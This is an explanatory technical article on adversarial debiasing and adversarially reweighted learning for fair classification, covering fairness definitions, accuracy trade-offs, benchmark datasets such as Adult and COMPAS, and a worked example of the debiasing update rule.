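# Adversarial reweighting and adversarial debiasing for fair classification: how they work and what they cost to train

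## What ordinary training does and what an adversary adds

Adversarial debiasing and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) are two ways of training a classifier to treat groups of people, such as women and men, more fairly. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. Both methods modify ordinary training by adding a second model, the adversary, trained toward an opposing goal. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes adversarial debiasing, in which the adversary predicts a person's group from the classifier's output and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARL, in which the adversary puts extra weight on the kinds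 of examples the classifier gets wrong, without any record of who belongs to which group.

### Training by average loss

Classification starts from a table of past cases. Each row, or example, holds a person's features $X$, such as income and credit history, and a label $Y$ that records the outcome, such as 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for one that wasn't. The classifier, or predictor, is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters. It uses the features to compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the label is 1. A threshold, often one half, converts the score into a decision $\hat Y$.

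Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and that measure is the loss. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. If someone repaid, a score of 0.9 costs 0.105 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.303, so confident mistakes are expensive. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

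$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, $1/n$. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the dominant paradigm for learning from labelled data.

No formula directly gives the best $\theta$ for a neural network, so the computer approaches it by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each step moves all the parameters slightly downhill, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau \nabla E(\theta_t)$, where $E$ is the average loss and $\tau$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. This is called stochastic gradient descent.

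Such a step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network processes the batch's features layer by layer to produce scores, from which the loss is computed. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the slope for every parameter at once. The backward pass makes large networks trainable. Nudging each of $D$ parameters separately to measure its effect on the loss would take on the order of $D$ forward passes, as Peyré explains, whereas the backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass, up to a modest constant factor. An adversary adds training time because it is a second model with its own forward and backward passes.

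### What the average hides

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training examples come from group A and 100 from group B, and that each wrong decision has a loss of 1. One model errs on 5 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, which makes 45 + 40 = 85 mistakes and an average loss of 0.085. A second model errs on 8 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B, which makes 72 + 15 = 87 mistakes and an average loss of 0.087. ERM picks the first model because its average loss is lower, even though the second would reduce group B's error rate from 40 to 15 percent with only two more mistakes overall.

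*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) named this pattern representation disparity. If group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the population and has average loss $R_k$, the overall loss is $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$, so a group with a small $\alpha_k$ can have a high loss with little effect on the total. Training has to favor one group over the other only when no available model does well on both, either because the models are too simple or because the small group supplies too few examples to learn from.

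The disparity can also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service whose users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, and retrained the model by ERM on those who remained. Two groups started with equal numbers and equally high accuracy. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, ERM then shifted the model towards the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

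Deleting the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups) from the table before training leaves other features that carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this "fairness through unawareness" for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Sometimes a single feature is enough, such as a first name on a résumé, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). More often many weak clues add up, as the textbook chapter *Classification* illustrates with browsing history. Suppose two groups are equally common and the average of a bell-shaped feature differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best possible guess of group from that feature is right 54 percent of the time. With a hundred independent features of the same kind, it is right 84 percent of the time.

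Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a small artificial example. A coin flip sets the group, $r = 0$ or $1$. A hidden quantity $v$ varies around $r$, and two noisy readings $u$ and $w$ vary around $v$. The label is 1 when $w$ is positive, and the predictor receives $r$ and $u$. Ordinary training gave a score of roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Deleting $r$ would leave $u$, which averages one unit higher in one group, so the scores would still differ. Adversarial debiasing gave roughly $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels the group difference in $u$, a correction that would be impossible if the protected attribute $r$ had been deleted.

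### Four definitions of fairness, and AUC

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative, makes the comparison separately among people with the same true label:

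$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

For $y = 1$, this makes the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the predictor approves) equal across groups, and for $y = 0$ it does the same for the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves). Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the $y = 1$ condition, on the reasoning that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

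These definitions can conflict when the groups differ in base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other would repay a loan. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity. But it violates demographic parity because it approves 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. Their argument depends on the quality of the labels, however. *Classification* warns that if past injustice shaped who counts as a good risk, equal error rates measured against those labels achieve little.

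Max-min fairness asks a different question. It ignores the gap between groups and looks for the model $h$ under which the worst-off group does best:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \min_{s} \; U_s(h)$$

Here $U_s(h)$ is the model's utility for group $s$, which can be any standard measure of accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues take the principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups are better than equal accuracies of 0.75.

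Their measure of utility is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC needs no threshold, and it is hard to inflate on imbalanced data, where a model can get high accuracy by always predicting the common label. However, an AUC computed within one group compares members of that group only with each other. If every score in the group fell by the same amount, its AUC would not change, but fewer of its members would clear a common threshold. A model can therefore have a good AUC in every group and still show large violations of demographic parity and equalized odds.

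### Training against a second model

ERM has one model and one quantity to push down. Adversarial training has two models that push the same quantity in opposite directions. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, made the idea popular for producing images: a generator makes fakes, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real pictures. In general form, with $\theta$ for the predictor's parameters, $\phi$ for the adversary's and $V$ for the quantity in dispute, the problem is

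$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; V(\theta, \phi)$$

The formula's inner loop holds the predictor fixed and trains the adversary until $V$ is as high as possible. The outer loop then updates the predictor by one step to lower $V$ against this strong adversary, and the inner loop runs again. This is useful for fairness because nobody has to specify in advance how the predictor leaks group information or where its errors cluster. Training the adversary exposes these weaknesses, and the predictor's own training objective then penalises them.

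Few people run the inner loop to completion. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation and that, on a finite dataset, the discriminator would overfit, or memorise its training examples. They instead alternated $k$ adversary steps with one generator step, and used $k = 1$ because it required the least computation. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) reports that later image work used two or five adversary steps. It also states that the shortcut makes sense only if each outer step is small enough that the best adversary barely changes.

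Training both players with gradient steps can fail to reach the solution even in a simple game. In the game $V = xy$, one player adjusts $x$ to lower $V$ and the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ simultaneously, each step multiplies their squared distance from the solution by $1 + \eta^2$, so they spiral outwards. If they take turns with small steps, they circle the solution without reaching it. The average of their positions can still approach the solution in simple games like this one. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) notes that in more complex games, training with equal learning rates can cycle or diverge. The paper also proves that a much larger learning rate for the maximising player makes training converge to an approximate stationary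 point, provided that $V$ is concave (dome-shaped) in that player's variables. This condition generally fails when the adversary is a neural network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly classes alternating gradient steps as practical methods rather than exact solvers, so a finished training run does not prove that the model is fair.

### The two methods side by side

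In adversarial debiasing, the adversary guesses the protected attribute from the predictor's output. The predictor is trained to lower its own prediction loss and raise the adversary's loss. The adversary's other inputs determine which definition of fairness the method targets. If the adversary receives only the score, the score improves its guesses only when scores differ between groups, so preventing that improvement amounts to demographic parity. For equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true label. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor's output reveals something about group, but the label already provides that information, so the output helps the adversary only if it reveals more than the label does. For equal opportunity, they train the adversary only on examples with a positive label.

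Some versions attach the adversary to the predictor's internal representation instead of its output. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. A two-layer adversary takes the hidden features at each step as input and predicts the student's group.

In ARL, the adversary receives the features and true label of each training example and returns a weight, and the predictor minimises the weighted loss. Neither uses the protected attribute. ARL assumes that group membership is correlated with the remaining features and labels, so an adversary that gives more weight to regions of high error will often give more weight to a disadvantaged group. The same correlations explain why deleting the protected attribute from the data is not enough to make a classifier fair.

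| | Adversarial debiasing | Adversarially reweighted learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's input | Predictor's output or internal representation, plus the true label for equalized odds | Features and true label of each example |
| Adversary's output | A guess at the protected attribute | A weight for each example |
| Group labels in training | Required | Not required |
| Fairness goal | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity | Max-min fairness |
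| Group labels in evaluation | Required | Required |

A team that chooses ARL because it has no group labels still has to find some for a test set. Lahoti and colleagues removed the protected attributes from their training data but used them to compute the AUC of each group, and they acknowledge that without such data it is hard to tell whether the method worked. Many organisations lack this data for legal reasons. American creditors, for example, generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex. An organisation can instead infer group membership from correlated features, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) caution in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that a weak proxy can overstate or understate the bias.

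### Three standard datasets

Most of the evidence on both methods comes from a few public datasets. Adult contains answers to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Law School, also called LSAC after the Law School Admission Council, which collected it, covers students at 163 American law schools in 1991. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the dataset's usual task as predicting who passes the bar exam. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after the commercial tool that scored their risk in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a defendant is arrested again within two years.

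Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 17 of Law School in the fairness research they surveyed. Adult and COMPAS are popular despite their flaws. Adult's $50,000 income threshold is arbitrary, and moving it changes both accuracy and fairness results. The COMPAS labels record arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, rebuilt the income data from census sources and published newer tables to replace Adult.

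The three datasets also differ in how well the other columns predict group membership. Lahoti and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict race from the remaining features and the label. It was right for 90 percent of people in Adult, 94 percent in Law School and 61 percent in COMPAS. For sex, the figures were 84, 58 and 78 percent. When one group is a large majority, always predicting that group is already accurate, so the high figures for race probably overstate how much the features reveal. The low figure for race in COMPAS is harder to explain by group size, and ARL has the least information about race in that dataset.

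## Choosing a fairness target and the accuracy it must cost

A classifier trained for fairness is often less accurate than one trained by ERM. Part of the loss can come from the fairness target, because some definitions of fairness rule out the most accurate classifiers whatever the training method. The rest comes from the method, which may miss the best classifier that the target allows. Write $h^*$ for the most accurate classifier possible on the data, $h^*_F$ for the most accurate one that meets target $F$, and $h$ for the one that training produced. Then

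$$\text{acc}(h^*) - \text{acc}(h) = \underbrace{\text{acc}(h^*) - \text{acc}(h^*_F)}_{\text{set by the target}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(h^*_F) - \text{acc}(h)}_{\text{added by the method}}$$

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) use "inherent trade-off" to mean the part of the accuracy loss that the fairness target sets. Better training cannot reduce this part, but a different target or better data can.

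Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on Adult and COMPAS at each permitted level of equalized-odds violation. Two existing methods came close to that limit. One trains under explicit fairness constraints and the other adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier, so neither uses an adversary. Training and test data came from the same records, which removes sampling error, so the methods may fall further below the limit on new people. The researchers then deleted entries at random, up to 70 percent of them for women in Adult but only 10 percent for men, and the limit dropped. When data are missing in this way, a team gains more from better data on women than from a better algorithm.

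Neither $h^*$ nor $h^*_F$ is observable, but the accuracy loss of any classifier that meets the target is an upper bound on the loss the target requires. If one method reaches parity with a loss of one percentage point, a method that loses four is losing at least three more than parity requires.

### The floor under demographic parity

Demographic parity has a minimum cost that follows from the base rates alone. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved it with a short argument. For group $a$, let $p_a$ be the base rate, $q_a$ the rate of positive predictions and $e_a$ the error rate. Without mistakes, $q_a$ would equal $p_a$. Each false positive pushes $q_a$ up and each false negative pushes it down, so the two rates can differ by no more than the share of mistakes:

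$$|p_a - q_a| \le e_a$$

Under demographic parity both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, $q$. The distance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is at most the distance from $p_0$ to $q$ plus the distance from $q$ to $p_1$, and therefore

$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\le\; e_0 + e_1$$

The two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference. The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor was trained, so the bound applies to every method, including adversarial debiasing.

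In the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 3,256 of 10,860 men (30.0 percent) and 590 of 5,421 women (10.9 percent) earned more than $50,000. Under parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 0.19, so at least one of them must be 9.5 percent or higher. Overall accuracy depends more on the men, who make up two thirds of the test set. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity would therefore classify every man correctly and give a positive prediction to 30 percent of women, including all who earned more than $50,000. It would misclassify 19.1 percent of women, for an overall error of 0.333 × 0.191, or 6.4 percent. No classifier that satisfies parity can be more than 93.6 percent accurate on this test set.

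Real classifiers have error rates well above this floor even without satisfying parity. Before debiasing, Zhang and colleagues' classifier violated parity and still misclassified 17.4 percent of men and 7.1 percent of women, which sums to 0.245. The floor measures the accuracy lost to parity relative to a perfect classifier. Relative to the best achievable classifier, the loss can be smaller, and Xian and colleagues point out that it can even be zero. Suppose the base rates are 30 and 10 percent and the features carry no information about the label. The most accurate classifier then predicts a negative for everyone, which already satisfies parity. Its error rates sum to 0.40, twice the floor, but parity causes none of that error.

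Allowing a parity gap lowers the floor by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on a slightly smaller version of Adult, where the floor for exact parity is 0.197. They trained a network with an adversary that predicted sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the weight on the adversary's loss.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
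|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A weight of 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly narrowed the gap further. Nearly all of that extra loss came from the method rather than from parity, because the network trained with a weight of 5 had almost the same gap without it.

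### Targets without a floor, and levelling down

Equalized odds has no such minimum, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates. The proof for demographic parity does not apply because equalized odds does not require the groups to have the same rate of positive predictions. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in each group.

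Equalized odds can still lower accuracy substantially when the classifier is imperfect. If the features predict the outcome better for one group, the groups' true and false positive rates can match only if that easier group does no better than the harder one. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measured this on Adult, COMPAS and newer Californian income data. They took scores from an ordinary model and calculated the best decision rule under exact equalized odds, judging it by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the harder group did as well as any threshold on those scores would allow, so the entire loss in performance fell on the easier group.

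A gap can close through levelling down, in which the better-off group gets worse results while the worse-off group gains little or nothing. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset. Before debiasing for equalized odds, their classifier identified 2,062 of the 3,256 high-earning men and 325 of the 590 high-earning women. Afterwards it identified 1,840 men and 327 women. The difference in true positive rates shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, almost entirely because the classifier missed 222 more men. It also gave 193 more women a false positive, which brought their false positive rate close to the men's. Whether those women are worse off depends on how the prediction is used, since a mistaken loan offer and a mistaken tax audit have very different effects.

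Max-min fairness does not reward levelling down, because making the better-off group worse does not help the worst-off group. It need not lower average accuracy either. If the classifier can tell the groups apart and is flexible enough to use a separate rule for each, training can optimise each group's rule independently, a property that Xian and colleagues use in their analysis. Using the best rule for each group then maximises both average accuracy and the worst-off group's accuracy.

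Max-min fairness can reduce overall accuracy when one limited model has to serve everyone. In the previous section's example of 1,000 people, lowering group B's error rate from 40 to 15 percent added two mistakes overall. The base rates don't set a minimum for this loss.

### Why the targets conflict

A team cannot avoid the choice by asking for everything. Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, each the same in both groups as equalized odds requires. The rate of positive predictions in group $a$ is

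$$q_a = t\,p_a + f\,(1 - p_a)$$

Demographic parity also requires $q_0 = q_1$. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives $(t - f)(p_0 - p_1) = 0$. When the base rates differ, $t$ must equal $f$, so the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate and is useless for telling them apart.

Parity and equalized odds still conflict when each holds only approximately. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the parity gap plus the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates) is at least $|p_0 - p_1|$ times $|t - f|$, using either group's $t - f$. Zhang and colleagues' debiased classifier had a $t - f$ of about 0.49 for both sexes, so on Adult the two gaps had to sum to at least 0.09. Its equalized-odds gap was 0.01 and its parity gap was 0.10. It could not have achieved parity with that $t - f$ and such a small equalized-odds gap.

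Many users also want a score to be calibrated, so that among people with a score of 0.7, in any group, 70 percent have a positive label. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk tool labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the scores were calibrated. Both statements can be true. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group $a$ equals that group's base rate $p_a$. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of people with positive and negative labels, and suppose these are the same in both groups. Then $p_a = m_1 p_a + m_0(1 - p_a)$, and subtracting across groups gives $m_1 - m_0 = 1$ whenever the base rates differ. Everyone with a positive label must then score 1 and everyone else 0, so only a perfect score can meet both conditions.

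Calibration is also incompatible with full parity of scores when the two groups have different base rates. Parity requires the groups to have the same average score, but calibration makes each group's average equal to its own base rate.

### Removing group information overall or within each label

An adversary attached to a predictor's internal representation can push that representation to look the same in both groups overall, which would guarantee demographic parity, or to look the same in both groups among people who share a label, which would guarantee equalized odds. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

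Their main results come from normalizing flows rather than adversarial training. These flows are reversible transformations whose output distribution can be calculated, and the researchers trained them to match the groups' distributions. The results are therefore more relevant to the choice of target than to how an adversary behaves. To widen the difference in base rates, they deleted half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20 percent for women and 62 percent for men. Each cell below gives the results for ERM, overall removal and within-label removal, in that order, averaged over three training runs.

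| Task | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
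| X-ray, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

On the Dutch dataset, overall removal nearly eliminated the parity gap but multiplied the equalized-odds gap by six and lowered accuracy from 82 to 64 percent. Within-label removal kept accuracy at 81 percent but left most of the parity gap.

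Parity accounts for less than half of the drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Parikh and colleagues also matched the two groups' final scores directly, without changing the rest of the representation. The parity gap was again 0.01, but the AUC was 0.81. The rest of the drop therefore came from removing group information from the whole representation, which parity in the decisions does not require.

The equalized-odds results for within-label removal warrant some caution because the paper's run-by-run figures don't match its main results. On Adult, the run-by-run gaps are 0.41 to 0.48, but the main results give an average of 0.08. On Dutch, they are 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.03 in the main results. The AUC figures differ much less (0.84 on Adult and 0.86 to 0.87 on Dutch), so the evidence that within-label removal preserves predictive power is stronger than the evidence that it equalises error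 rates.

The adversarial runs are in the appendix and cover the X-ray tasks. Parikh and colleagues trained an overall and a within-label adversary at eight strengths with five random starts each, and neither version removed the information about sex. A probe could still recover it with an AUC of about 0.95. The overall adversary left equalized-odds gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two tasks, and the within-label adversary left 0.07 and 0.08, although only the within-label version targets equalized odds. The runs varied enough that this ranking may be chance. But the guarantees apply only when removal succeeds, and a small fairness gap is no proof that it did. (How to test for leftover group information is a matter for the section on keeping the two models in balance.)

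Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer overall removal to within-label removal. Within-label removal loses less AUC, and they argue that it also holds up when base rates change, such as when a disease becomes more common in one sex. Overall removal depends on the mix of sick and healthy people in each group, so it fails when that mix changes. When they trained with equal base rates and tested with very unequal ones, the parity gap after overall removal grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap after within-label removal fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

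Within-label removal has its own drawbacks, mainly worse calibration. On Adult, the gap between the average score and the actual base rate differed between the sexes by 0.02 under ERM, 0.15 under within-label removal, and 0.23 under overall removal. For a doctor, the same risk score could then mean different risks in women and men. Within-label removal can also hide real differences among the sick. If one sex tends to have more severe disease, matching the groups forces patients of different severity into the same representation. The conflict with calibration is less strict for yes-or-no decisions than for scores, since a calibrated score can sometimes yield equal error rates at suitable thresholds.

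The paper's own X-ray results also weaken the case against overall removal at moderate strength. At a setting of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, overall removal on the edema task cut the parity gap from 0.147 to 0.070 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.102 to 0.019, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.835. On cardiomegaly, the parity gap fell from 0.130 to 0.049 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.092 to 0.010, again with almost no loss of AUC. The AUC probably barely fell because ordinary training had encoded sex far more strongly than the diagnosis required. Calibration still worsened, and on Adult, overall removal left a larger equalized-odds gap than ERM at every strength.

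### A procedure for choosing

1. Ask whether the labels record what matters. If past discrimination shaped them, consider demographic parity or look for better labels. If they are reliable, consider equalized odds, equal opportunity or max-min fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest equal error rates for criminal justice and equal selection rates for hiring, but the arrest labels in COMPAS are a reason to examine even that advice case by case.

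2. Decide whether the harm lies in the gap or in poor performance for the worst-off group. In the allocation of jobs or loans, unequal treatment can be a wrong in itself. In diagnosis, making one group's results worse helps no patient, which favors max-min fairness.

3. Calculate each group's base rate. For demographic parity, multiply the difference by the smaller group's share of the population to get the minimum overall error. If the base rates are nearly equal, parity and equalized odds hardly conflict.

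4. Find out how people will use the output. If they will read the score as a probability, calibration matters, and it is safer to equalise error rates in the final decisions than in the scores.

5. Estimate the target's price before training an adversary. Take the scores of an ordinary model and pick a separate threshold for each group so that the decisions meet the target on held-out data. The accuracy lost is a ceiling on what the target must cost a classifier that may use group membership. The exercise gives a benchmark even where the law forbids such thresholds in practice.

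6. Set a tolerated gap and a minimum performance for each group, instead of demanding a gap of zero. The minimum guards against levelling down. Report the criteria that were not chosen as well, because Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another.

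## Training against an adversary that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing turns demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity into a guessing problem. If the predictor's score doesn't help any model guess a person's group, the scores have the same distribution in every group, so any threshold gives every group the same approval rate.

### Origins in hidden layers

The method began with internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network's hidden layers compute on the way to a prediction. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained four networks together. An encoder turned a person's features into a representation. From that representation, a decoder reconstructed the features, a predictor estimated the label, and an adversary estimated the protected attribute. The encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same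 representation, but the prediction and reconstruction losses prevent this because such a representation would be useless. They aimed only at demographic parity, and they alternated strictly between updating the adversary and updating the other three networks.

The examples used to train the adversary can change the fairness target. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), Beutel, Chen and colleagues attached an adversary to the hidden layer of an income predictor for the Adult dataset. Training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalise true positive rates between women and men, while training it only on low earners did the most to equalise true negative rates.

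Samples with equal numbers of women and men narrowed the fairness gaps much more than samples with the dataset's two-to-one ratio of men to women. The balanced samples also gave results that varied less over ten runs, but they lowered accuracy more. In most cases, 500 examples with known sex, 1.5 percent of the training data, had a clear effect. A team can therefore use the method when it knows the protected attribute for only a small sample of people.

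### What the adversary receives

Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary from the hidden layer to the predictor's output. Its inputs and training examples depend on the target:

| Target | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples | Adversary's best loss if the score adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | All | $H(A)$ |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | All | $H(A \mid Y)$ |
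| Equal opportunity | Score | Positive labels only | $H(A \mid Y=1)$ |

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the protected attribute, the lowest average cross-entropy that a model can reach if it knows only the size of each group. $H(A \mid Y)$ is the same quantity for a model that also knows each person's true label. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly define equalized odds in words as independence "given $\hat{Y}$", the prediction, but their formula and experiments correctly condition on the true label $Y$.

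The adversary has to receive the predictor's score rather than its yes-or-no decision. A small change in the predictor's parameters usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the decisions provide no gradient for training the predictor.

The same set-up works when the label or the protected attribute is continuous. In one test, a model completed word analogies, and the protected attribute was how far the answer's word vector lay along a "gender direction". Debiasing changed the top completions of "he is to she as doctor is to" from nurse, nanny and fiancée to nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician. Nurse stayed first because it was the nearest word to doctor in that set of vectors.

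### The update rule and the training loop

Let $W$ be the predictor's parameters and $U$ the adversary's. The prediction loss $L_P$ depends on $W$, and the adversary's loss $L_A$ depends on both, because the adversary's input comes from the predictor. Write $g_P = \nabla_W L_P$ for the task gradient and $g_A = \nabla_W L_A$ for the adversary's gradient, both taken with respect to the predictor's parameters. The predictor's update is

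$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(g_P \;-\; \frac{g_P \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A \;-\; \alpha\, g_A\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term is the ordinary ERM step. The second is the projection of $g_P$ on $g_A$, the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it leaves a step that neither helps nor hurts the adversary. The third term then pushes the adversary's loss up, with a strength set by $\alpha$. If $g_A$ is zero, the projection counts as zero.

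One pass through the training loop looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples with features, true labels and protected attributes.
2. Run the predictor on the features to get scores, and compute $L_P$.
3. Run the adversary on the scores, adding the true labels if the target is equalized odds, and compute $L_A$.
4. Compute $\nabla_U L_A$ and update the adversary to lower its loss.
5. Compute $g_P$ and $g_A$ separately by backpropagation through the predictor. (The second gradient takes extra computation, which a later section counts.)
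6. Combine the two gradients with the formula above and update the predictor.
7. Repeat with a new batch. When training ends, discard the adversary and keep the predictor.

The protected attribute appears only in the adversary's loss. The finished predictor doesn't need it as an input, though Zhang and colleagues usually supply it. Supplying it can help, as in their artificial example in the first section, where the predictor used the attribute to cancel a group difference in another feature.

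### One step worked through

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, the task gradient is $(2, 1)$, the adversary's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The projection of $(2,1)$ on $(1,0)$ is $(2,0)$, so the combined gradient is

$$(2,1) - (2,0) - 0.2\,(1,0) = (-0.2,\; 1)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by $(0.02, -0.1)$. To a first approximation, each loss changes by the dot product of its gradient and this movement. The task loss changes by $2(0.02) + 1(-0.1) = -0.06$ and the adversary's loss by $1(0.02) + 0(-0.1) = +0.02$, both in the intended direction. The table compares this step with simpler ones.

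| Step | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $(2, 1)$ | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Unprojected, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $(1.8, 1)$ | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Projection alone, $\alpha = 0$ | $(0, 1)$ | −0.10 | 0 |
| Full rule, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $(-0.2, 1)$ | −0.06 | +0.02 |

The unprojected step improves the adversary's guesses almost as much as ordinary training does. The full rule raises the adversary's loss by $\eta\alpha\lVert g_A\rVert^2$ whatever the task gradient is, but it doesn't guarantee that the task loss falls. In this example, the task loss falls only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

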